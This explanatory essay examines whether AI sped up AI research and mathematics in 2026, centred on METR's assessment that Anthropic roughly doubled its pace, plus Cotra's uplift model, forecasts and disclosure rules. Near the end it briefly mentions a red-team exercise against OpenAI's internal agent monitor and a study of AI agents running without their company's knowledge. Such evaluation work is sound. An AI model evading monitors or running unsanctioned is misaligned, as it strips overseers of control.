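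Cunningham and Rush offered four possible reasons why AI had sped up some fields more than others, one of which is spending. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of credits for using its Mythos Preview model to find and fix software flaws, while nobody had publicly spent nearly as much running agents on a contest like nanoGPT. If spending explains the gap, progress on efficiency could speed up soon after someone funds it.

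AI may also find some kinds of discovery harder than others, relative to people. METR did not know why efficiency would be among the harder kinds. Difficulty in checking answers cannot be the whole explanation, since anyone with the right chips can check a nanoGPT record in minutes. Missing or late records could also flatten some of the curves by obscuring changes.

The remaining explanation is secrecy. AI companies have strong reasons to keep efficient training methods to themselves, and they publish only occasional examples. Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one step in training Gemini 23 percent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 percent. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped make text generation over 15 percent more efficient.

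Anthropic also limited how much Fable 5 would help the public with work such as building systems to train frontier models. Outsiders may therefore get less help from AI than the company's own researchers. They may also miss the most valuable ideas because they work with small models. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, new algorithms bring larger efficiency gains as models grow.

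### The autumn of 2026

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of 372 mathematical results at once on 6 October. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computing, in a manuscript dated 23 September. A chart of discoveries by release date would show a large spike on 6 October, although the work was done earlier. The release showed that a company could hold hundreds of discoveries that outsiders could not count.

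This and later releases changed two of METR's efficiency series as well as the lists of open problems. One series tracked the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω. Multiplying two n by n tables of numbers takes roughly n^ω steps when n is very large, so a lower exponent means a faster method. Between 1990 and 2024, mathematicians lowered the best known value from 2.3755 to 2.3713. OpenAI's October algorithm lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, a drop about 29 times as large as the one over those 34 years. Three weeks later, the computer scientist Amir Shpilka explained the method in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

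On 24 November, OpenAI proved in a 111-page paper that no method of matrix multiplication can have an exponent below 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the paper for general readers. The series therefore cannot record any further progress. It was never a good guide to the speed of AI training, because a method with a lower exponent can still be slower for matrices of the sizes people use.

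The nanoGPT record also fell, from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. Brunborg (2026) announced the result on 28 October in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, which used hints based on short sequences of text. This sixfold speedup was larger than all the others since the start of 2025 combined. It came from a single idea, so it could be a one-off, and the idea may not help with larger models.

Progress in the contest had probably sped up before that. Entrants took about 14 months to get from 214 seconds at the start of 2025 to 86 in March 2026, a factor of 2.5. They took about seven more months to reach 39.9 seconds, a factor of 2.2, which is roughly one and a half times the earlier pace. The evidence is thin, since a few good ideas could account for the change, but METR's August finding of no clear change no longer describes this series well.

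The evidence from mathematics became much stronger. In August, METR had set aside the seven Millennium Prize Problems as too sparse to be useful, since people had solved only one since 2000. AI then solved two within about two months, the Navier–Stokes problem on the flow of fluids and the Riemann hypothesis. At the old rate of one solution in 26 years, two in two months would be roughly a one-in-50,000 coincidence, so even a very sparse series can reveal a change if it is large enough.

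The results came from more than one company. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November. Two days later, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that the week felt like the beginning of a singularity, and hoped it would be limited to "our little corner of the world", meaning hard mathematics.

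### Science as a whole

Most of science had shown no such surge by the end of 2025. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) examined twenty years of arXiv records and the full text of about 70,000 papers. The number of papers on AI had more than quadrupled in recent years, but growth in other fields had picked up only slightly. Authors who had posted papers before 2020 were putting their names on more papers each year, mainly because teams were getting larger. When Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the output of this group was nearly flat. The number of theorems per paper had not risen either.

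Brand also had GPT-5.4 look for errors in 4,800 proofs. The error rate was, if anything, higher in 2025 than in earlier years. Errors that AI can catch should have become rarer if mathematicians were routinely checking their work with AI, so this suggests that many authors were not yet using it even where it could easily have helped.

Brand thinks people's attention may be the bottleneck, since researchers still have to understand what AI produces, and that the best models may cost too much for many researchers. His data mostly end before the changes METR found. For example, the number of combinatorics papers averaged 368 a month in 2025 and was still 377 in January 2026, just before it began to double.

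More papers would not necessarily mean faster progress. Narayanan argues that individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and that AI could worsen the slowdown if everyone uses similar models and arrives at similar ideas. He says true progress "only becomes clear in retrospect". That claim is too strong for a nanoGPT record, which anyone can check immediately, but reasonable for a new theory whose uses nobody knows yet.

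### Naam's case against an explosion

In September 2026, before most of these results, Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI was improving very quickly but showed no sign of an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one in less time than the last. He accepted that AI was already helping to improve itself, but estimated that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His estimate uses a model by nine economists, two of whom introduce their work in METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

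A simplified version shows what that means. Suppose each gain in AI capability leads to a further gain r times as large, which leads to another, and so on. The gains add up to

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r).

The process keeps going by itself only if r is at least 1. If the feedback is 5 to 10 times too weak for that, r lies between 0.1 and 0.2, and all the later rounds together add only 11 to 25 percent to the original gain.

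Naam's strongest argument is about the cost of progress. AI companies have been spending exponentially more on computing and research. If this still does not produce runaway progress, new ideas are probably getting harder to find, and companies may need better AI just to maintain their pace. This would explain how AI can do more and more of the research with no visible intelligence explosion, even if no discoveries are being kept secret. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar view. They found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each further step required more research spending.

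Company data also support Naam's view that AI still struggles with real research. Naam later compared figures from OpenAI and Google with benchmark trends. Those figures imply that, around the start of September, models succeeded 80 percent of the time only on research tasks of up to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

One reply is that the most important gains are unpublished. METR considered it quite plausible that AI companies were finding more efficient methods at an increasing rate without disclosing them. It later estimated from Anthropic's private data that the company's progress had doubled in speed. Naam objects that outsiders cannot check the most important evidence for that estimate, and he asks companies to publish more. His own data came mainly from OpenAI and Google, so it cannot rule out a speed-up at Anthropic.

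The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith also quotes, expects AI to progress in AI research as it has in mathematics. Both fields have answers that people can check, and both reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from different areas. In such fields, AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. The comparison is weaker for large training experiments, which take far more time and computing to check than a proof does. Still, the autumn results make it risky to infer from a field's flat series that AI will remain weak there. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

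The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because an AI company could double its pace of progress with feedback far too weak to cause an intelligence explosion.

### What would count against each side

Some obvious public signs, such as revenue growth, could not settle whether AI research was being automated. In the spring of 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported that the revenue of leading AI companies had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But combined revenue can grow at an increasing rate even if no single company's does. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster-growing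 company makes up more of the total each year.

Todd also noted that the price of renting AI chips, which normally fell by about 30 percent a year, had risen by 30 percent in four months. The rise could mean better algorithms had made each chip more valuable, or just that more people wanted to use AI for coding.

Stronger evidence against Naam would be a series of speed-ups, each arriving sooner than the last, while spending on computing and research grew no faster than before. Outsiders could look for this by measuring how much computing open-weight models need to reach a given level of performance. That amount would have to fall at an ever-increasing rate. A single lasting increase in the rate would show acceleration but would not refute his claim that the feedback is too weak to cause runaway progress.

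Large secret gains should eventually show up in products. A company can hide a training method, but it has to release better models to sell them. If it always releases them six months late, outsiders see the same acceleration six months later. To hide a doubled pace completely, it would have to keep lengthening the delay. After one year at the doubled pace, it could release only what it had six months earlier, and after two years only what it had a year earlier. If its released models stayed on the old trend for a year or two and the delay did not grow, any secret gains would have to be small.

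## The 2026 assessment of Anthropic and the cause of the speed-up

Outsiders usually can't measure a model until the company releases it, but in 2026 METR could also look at scores for Anthropic's unreleased models. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

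METR published its assessment on 5 November. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They based their judgment partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. The main public evidence is a trend in benchmark scores.

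### The benchmark trend

METR measured the progress of Anthropic's models with AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR estimated that their scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous nineteen months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The true uncertainty is wider than this interval. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Solving a few more of the hardest tasks is a large improvement if they are much harder than the rest, but a small one if they are only slightly harder. Under different analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

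The estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make later progress look faster and 1.9 too high. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Tuning could have made other companies' earlier progress look faster than it was, in which case Anthropic's own record may be the better guide.

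The estimate is a ratio, so it depends as much on the earlier rate as on the recent one. Suppose the index rose by 29 points in the latest year. If it had been rising by 15 points a year before, progress sped up 1.9-fold, but if it had been rising by 21, progress sped up only 1.4-fold. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR gave slow earlier growth at Anthropic and overfitting to benchmarks as reasons its estimate might be too high.

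### With and without unreleased models

Mowshowitz writes that someone who saw only the public scores of Anthropic's released models could reasonably have argued that there was a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Mythos is a family of models that scored well above Anthropic's earlier Opus models.

A one-time jump and a faster trend can look identical for a while. If an index normally rises by 15 points a year, a one-time jump of 14 points and a lasting rise in the rate to 29 points a year both produce a gain of 29 points in the first year. In the second year, the index gains 15 points if there was only a jump and 29 if the trend is faster. Observers therefore need scores from models that came after the jump, and some of those models were still unreleased in the autumn of 2026.

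One of the unreleased models was Anthropic's Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that it appeared to be stronger than Mythos, but that the company said in August it had no plans to release it. METR dated the unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees could first use them. With their scores added, a lasting rise in the pace explained the data better than a single jump. According to Mowshowitz, the scores also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's documentation for a Haiku model, to about 1.9.

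The unreleased models add less independent evidence than one would expect from their number. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of forum posts, points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models. Each of the two may share an underlying model with its public counterpart. Each scores only 1.6 or 1.7 points above that counterpart, about three weeks of progress at the new rate.

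dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper slope also fitted well. The slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier one. When the steeper slope began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to make use of the model, it was 1.69 times the earlier one. dprkay's own guess was that progress had been about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and had only recently approached twice the old pace. But the errors in the scores are so large that dprkay also thought a single straight line might underlie them.

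This analysis makes a steady doubling since October 2025 less certain, though it still points to an acceleration. If Mythos brought a jump and then sped up research, the lasting acceleration began in 2026. A trend line that allows a change in slope but not a jump would date that acceleration too early, as may have happened with reasoning models in 2024.

### How much was due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Compute can still be responsible for much of the progress. If it triples every year, it raises capabilities at a steady rate, and it makes the trend steeper only if it starts growing faster.

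Likewise, a research staff that grows by half every year helps maintain the pace as ideas get harder to find, but the pace rises only if hiring speeds up. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring. Another researcher favored an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it was not AI.

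METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025. In August, Anthropic had been fairly confident that such causes explained that year's speed-up. The timing supports this, since a model released in October 2025 came from research done in the months before, when AI helped less. Even at the end of 2025, Anthropic's staff were merging only about 2.5 times as much code as before, compared with eight times as much by the following spring.

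METR thought that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. METR called this a guess. It had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. Some of the interviewees' comments do show how AI could help. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that people used to leave some ideas untested because each took a day or two of work, and that they now tried many more. AI could not yet make very important contributions to model training entirely by itself, though researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

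The 80 percent is AI's share of the extra speed, not of all progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra is 0.9, of which AI accounts for about 0.7 and other causes for about 0.2. Without AI, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

The trend could bend in October 2025 for one reason and stay steep a year later for another, because new methods often give gains that run out. Suppose a better training method doubled the pace for six months and then stopped helping, while AI gradually sped up the rest of the research. The chart would show one steady line, although the cause of the faster pace had changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gave a similar account. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the report's statement that AI models had been "a key factor in the faster trends continuing".

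This explanation depends on what would have happened without AI, which nobody observed. A company could learn more by having some teams work without its newest models for a few weeks, but METR's developer trials showed how unwilling people are to give up such tools. If several companies had found the same new training method but used AI to different degrees, comparing their progress might also give some evidence of how much AI contributed.

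### From doubled progress to tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated on 6 November that doubling the pace would require speeding them up by a factor of around 10.

Cotra begins by treating AI capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", which are better methods that get the same result from less compute. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add up. Let a be the share of past progress that came from better methods. If methods now improve m times as fast and compute grows as before, the overall acceleration is

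A = (1 − a) + a × m.

If half of past progress came from methods, researchers have to improve methods three times as fast to double the overall pace. If two-thirds came from methods, they have to improve them 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allowed for a wider range of two to three times.

Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas model in which labour and compute for experiments are equally important. In this model, finding methods two to three times as quickly with the same compute takes four to nine times as much effective labour.

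The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose that after a normal year of progress, each new idea takes 30 percent more labour to find, and the company hires enough people to make up for it. If the company finds ideas three times as fast, the labour needed per idea rises by a factor of 1.3³, or about 2.2, in one year. Normal hiring still makes up for only a factor of 1.3, so AI has to make up for the remaining factor of 1.7. An uplift of nine at the start of the year would have to reach about 15 by the end. Cotra, who assumed only several months of acceleration from AI, settled on roughly 10 and called the figure very uncertain.

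The next table shows how the estimate changes when only one assumption differs from the first row. It leaves out the last step.

| Assumption | How much faster methods must improve | Uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the pace, half of past progress came from methods, labour and compute matter equally | 3 times | 9 |
| Two-thirds of past progress came from methods | 2.5 times | 6.3 |
| AI alone raises the pace by a factor of 1.7 | 2.4 times | 5.8 |
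| AI alone raises the pace by a factor of 1.3 | 1.6 times | 2.6 |
| Labour has an exponent of 0.55, as Greenblatt estimates | 3 times | 7.4 |
| Labour has an exponent of only 0.3 | 3 times | 39 |
| Compute for experiments is twice what the old trend would have given | 3 times | 4.5 |

The required uplift depends heavily on the size of AI's own contribution. METR guesses that AI causes 80 percent of the acceleration, which implies a factor of about 1.7 and lowers the required uplift from 9 to under 6. The last row could also matter, because METR's confident finding about compute concerned training. If Anthropic had also obtained much more compute for experiments, its researchers would have needed less help from AI.

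The Cobb-Douglas model also assumes that faster researchers can always partly make up for scarce compute. If each discovery instead requires a fixed amount of compute, no uplift would let researchers find methods three times as fast, and the doubling must have some other cause. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which counts somewhat against such a strict limit.

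Cotra found support in informal Slack polls of Anthropic staff, who said in October, by emoji reaction, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR gave the result little weight. In April, Redwood Research had thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's true uplift was as high as 4x.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the acceleration a given uplift would cause. Kwa's estimated uplift of about 2.5 for the spring of 2026 would make methods improve 1.6 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. Kwa's method gives an uplift of about 1.6 for the smaller rise in code at the end of 2025, which would mean an overall acceleration of only 1.1. An uplift of 10 would give an overall acceleration of just over 2.

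These figures fit METR's view that other causes mattered more at first. But they also mean that uplift would have had to grow fourfold between the spring and October for AI to be responsible for as much of the doubling as Cotra assumed. New models did arrive in those months, and Kwa counted only AI's help with code.

Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, with ten times as long to think, read and talk as well as to write code. She doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research as much.

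### Thirteen months

Anthropic took about ten months to report publicly that AI was significantly speeding up its research, if the faster period began in October 2025. The company was looking for a speed-up, because its safety policy required it to watch for a doubling.

| Date | Event | Months since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic's risk report considers full automation of research but not a large acceleration before it | 4 |
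| 15 July | Date of the models that the next risk report covers | 9 |
| August | Anthropic reports that AI has sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | 10 |
| Late September | Documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 | 11 |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns in its share-offering filing that it may notice an acceleration only afterwards | 12 |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold | 13 |
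| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment and its review of the August report | 13 |
| 10 November | Anthropic declares that it has met the threshold | 13 |

The public and private versions of the August report differed in emphasis. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

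Nobody can measure AI progress well enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, as METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 shows. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an estimate of 1.9 with that interval leaves roughly a 40 percent chance that the true factor is above 2. Anthropic could therefore truthfully report a best estimate below the threshold even if the chance of having crossed it was close to even.

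In its review of the August report, METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by 15 July. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Cotra thought that Anthropic had crossed it by October. These judgments can all be right, since Cotra's concerns a date three months later.

The definition of the threshold leaves further room for disagreement. One way to meet it is with a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and the company did not think it was close to that. The other is for the pace of progress to double, relative both to what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and to the fastest extended progress it achieved without such help. AI must also be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely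 to bring still greater acceleration.

METR's figure of 1.9 does not show whether Anthropic met this definition, because it compares recent progress with an average over nineteen months. If Anthropic's fastest extended progress without much AI was 20 percent above that average, the recent pace would be only about 1.6 times that fastest pace. The policy's definition also depends on what caused the speed-up, and METR had only its guess of 80 percent for that.

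Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had already measured. A day earlier, the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both can be true, since the documentation was about a single model and the declaration was about the direction of the company's research.

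The policy counts expected acceleration, so Anthropic did not have to wait until every uncertainty was resolved. It wrote in the filing that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators. But it did not say which models it expected to cause the acceleration, how much they would contribute or when, so readers of the filing could not judge its forecast of a doubling.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI was making Anthropic's research faster but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". By then the company had noticed the speed-up and accepted that AI was part of the cause. But more than a year after the date METR gives for the start of the speed-up, Anthropic still could not measure AI's effect with any precision.

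### Forecasts that were too low

Most forecasters had expected a smaller effect. Greenblatt had forecast a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up for 2026. The AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario many people considered too aggressive, was also surprised. The group calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, its members had used a model of AI progress to make forecasts, and even the most aggressive, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The new estimate put AI research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

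They then moved their forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo had given even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The group defines this as the point at which a company would rather do its research with only its AIs than with the best human team in the world working without AI. On 10 November, all of the update's authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Even with progress continuing at its recent pace, one of their simpler methods gave a date of July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in its assumptions.

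This was an unusually quick response to new evidence. Forecasters in the 1990s took about five years to accept that productivity was growing faster. But the METR report was the largest single influence on the new forecasts, so they do not independently confirm it. Greenblatt's range could also still be right. If the true acceleration were 1.3, which would not have surprised METR, and AI caused 80 percent of it, the speed-up from AI would be 1.24. The AI Futures Project would then have made a large revision because of a measurement error.

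The other outside evidence is mixed. Naam found that the length of research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's time horizons would predict. METR limited its estimate for Anthropic to well-specified tasks, so Naam's finding does not contradict it. But the finding weakens the assumption that a doubled pace on benchmarks means a doubled pace in open-ended research, which the forecasts for 2027 depend on.

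## Who is allowed to see the evidence

Naam had only the figures that OpenAI and Google chose to publish. METR saw much more at Anthropic but could not show readers most of its evidence. So how much people know about the speed of AI research depends a great deal on where they work.

If a company's models start to improve twice as fast as before, only some of its staff will know at first. If the company publishes its scores and methods, outsiders can check the speedup. But a member of Congress who has checked it may still do nothing, because she does not know whether her colleagues believe it. People can act together most easily when they all accept a fact and know that the others accept it too. The philosopher David Lewis analysed this situation, now called common knowledge, in *Convention* (1969). Common knowledge matters for any agreement to slow down, because a company that will slow down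 only if its rivals do needs to know what they believe.

METR's report made it common knowledge among people who follow AI that METR thought Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. Readers cannot check whether it had, so the doubling itself did not become common knowledge.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report without METR's consent. METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), the missing material included detailed estimates of AI's own contribution to model development, data on better algorithms, intermediate measurements from training, and forecasts for future models. METR also could not publish its details on possible bottlenecks.

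Anthropic's stated reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

METR could still publish its main conclusions, the benchmark trend and some of what staff had told it, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Besides the redactions, METR could not search Anthropic's systems freely, and the company turned down some requests for data. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, as Bot Mutiny notes. METR had not reached any conclusion on that question.

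The redactions weaken some of METR's conclusions more than others. The published scores alone suggest faster progress, and outsiders such as dprkay could test that claim by redrawing the chart. But outsiders cannot test METR's guess that AI caused most of the acceleration, because the most directly relevant estimates are redacted. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

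Readers have to take METR's word for what caused the speed-up. A reader might start with even odds that AI caused most of it, and think METR would reach that conclusion 80 percent of the time if it were true and 30 percent if it were false. After reading the report, she should put the probability at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73 percent. Seeing the evidence itself might have raised her estimate to 95 percent or lowered it to 40. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

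METR has some ties to Anthropic. It took no payment from the company but used free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that criticizing redactions could affect its access to companies. On the same day, METR published its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold by July, even though these ties would tend to make METR lenient.

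### Reasons to exaggerate, understate or hide

A company that sells shares gains if investors think its models are improving at an accelerating rate. According to *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026), Anthropic filed its prospectus, which has nearly 100 pages on the risks of investing, ten days before METR's report came out. American securities law makes a company liable for seriously misleading statements in a prospectus. This discourages companies from making up figures, but they can still choose the most impressive true ones, such as an eightfold rise in code, which sounds better than an uplift of two even with a caveat attached.

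In a safety report, by contrast, a company has an incentive to understate its progress, because crossing a threshold can oblige it to add safeguards and attracts regulators. This incentive could explain why Anthropic wrote "not yet by a factor of 2" rather than "roughly two", although the company may simply have been reporting its best estimate. A company can also avoid bad news by not measuring. In 2025 METR acknowledged that disclosure rules could discourage developers from looking for risks.

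Secrecy about methods hides evidence about how research is speeding up, whether that evidence would make the speed-up look larger or smaller.

These incentives affect different documents, so they don't cancel out. The same company could overstate AI's role to investors, understate the pace in a risk report and leave its best evidence out of both. A statement is more convincing when making it hurts the company. Anthropic's declaration on 10 November that it had met its threshold is hard to interpret by that test, because it had consequences under the company's safety policy, but Anthropic was also telling prospective shareholders that progress was very fast.

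### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both said they would watch for research automation, but with different thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a "High" level for models that help each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. One way to reach its "Critical" level is for AI to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain this for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 refers to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no number. A threefold speed-up due to AI could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's fivefold one, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether it counted as "substantially accelerating".

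Neither company has published an outside assessment like the one at Anthropic. They have released some relevant evidence, such as the efficiency gains from AlphaEvolve and GPT-5.6 Sol and the data on internal research tasks that Naam used. By early November 2026, METR's *Updates*, a list of the group's publications, included several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. For OpenAI, it included an October report on a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research tried to get past the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The exercise tested whether OpenAI would notice an agent misbehaving and did not estimate how fast research is going.

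These companies have shared some private information with the same outside evaluator, even though they are rivals. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), about the danger of AI agents running without their company's knowledge. According to METR's June progress report, all four gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information such as how they used them. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. But information about monitoring is probably easier to release than information about training methods, because rivals gain less from it.

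In late 2026, outsiders had a measured acceleration for Anthropic but no comparable measurement for the other two companies. This difference is not evidence that Anthropic was ahead of them.

### What each route would reveal

Governments and researchers have several ways to find out more. For each, the table shows who would see the evidence and what they would learn about research automation.

| Route | Who would see the evidence | What it would show |
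|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The public and a state office | How a company handles the risks of models it uses internally |
| New York's RAISE Act | The public and the state | Its safety framework and any serious incidents |
| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office | Whether a model sold in Europe could automate AI research |
| Bills in Congress | A new federal regulator | Test results, and under one draft the pace inside each company |
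| Confidential industry totals | An intermediary, with totals for the public | Average automation or acceleration across companies |
| Resident evaluators | The evaluators, with conclusions for the public | Pace and likely causes at one company |
| Subpoena | A congressional committee | Internal estimates and what executives believed |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must also regularly send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the public cannot request these summaries. The law defines a catastrophe by deaths or financial damage, so a doubling in the pace of research does not count as one. A company would have to mention the doubling only if its own assessment linked it to a catastrophe.

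SB 53 could still help indirectly. It prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger. Companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they have to describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days. Faster reporting is useful after a break-in, but an acceleration in research is not an incident and has no obvious day from which to count a deadline.

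The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that could create large-scale risks. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models by the time they put it on the European market. From these reports, the office could learn what a model can do, which is a leading indicator of automated research, but not necessarily how much faster the company's research has become. The office might never receive a report on a model that a company keeps for its own researchers.

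Three proposals in Congress, including Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, as Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None was law in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but the company may already have used the model in research for months by then. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would reveal the most. It would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which would require officials to measure the pace at every company covered. But most of the draft's provisions would take 18 months to start. If progress were twice as fast as before, those months would bring as much progress as three years at the old pace.

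Companies could instead give their figures in confidence to an intermediary that publishes only industry-wide figures. Suppose four companies report that their research has sped up by factors of 2, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1. The public would see an average of 1.45 and know that the industry had sped up, but not that one company had doubled its pace. The intermediary could add that at least one company was above 1.5, without naming it.

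With so few companies, even an average reveals something about the individual figures. The company whose figure is 2 can work out that the other three average about 1.27, and if only two companies took part, each could work out the other's exact figure. The US Census Bureau faces the same problem and withholds totals that would reveal a single firm's data. The companies would also have to measure acceleration in the same way, which they do not do now.

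Evaluators who work inside a company see more than any total could convey. In October, Anthropic gave a METR team access much like an employee's, two weeks before the team finished its assessment. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that the older terms did allow a veto, although Anthropic neither used it nor redacted anything from that review. Removing the veto protects the team's conclusion, but evidence can still be withheld, as the November redactions show.

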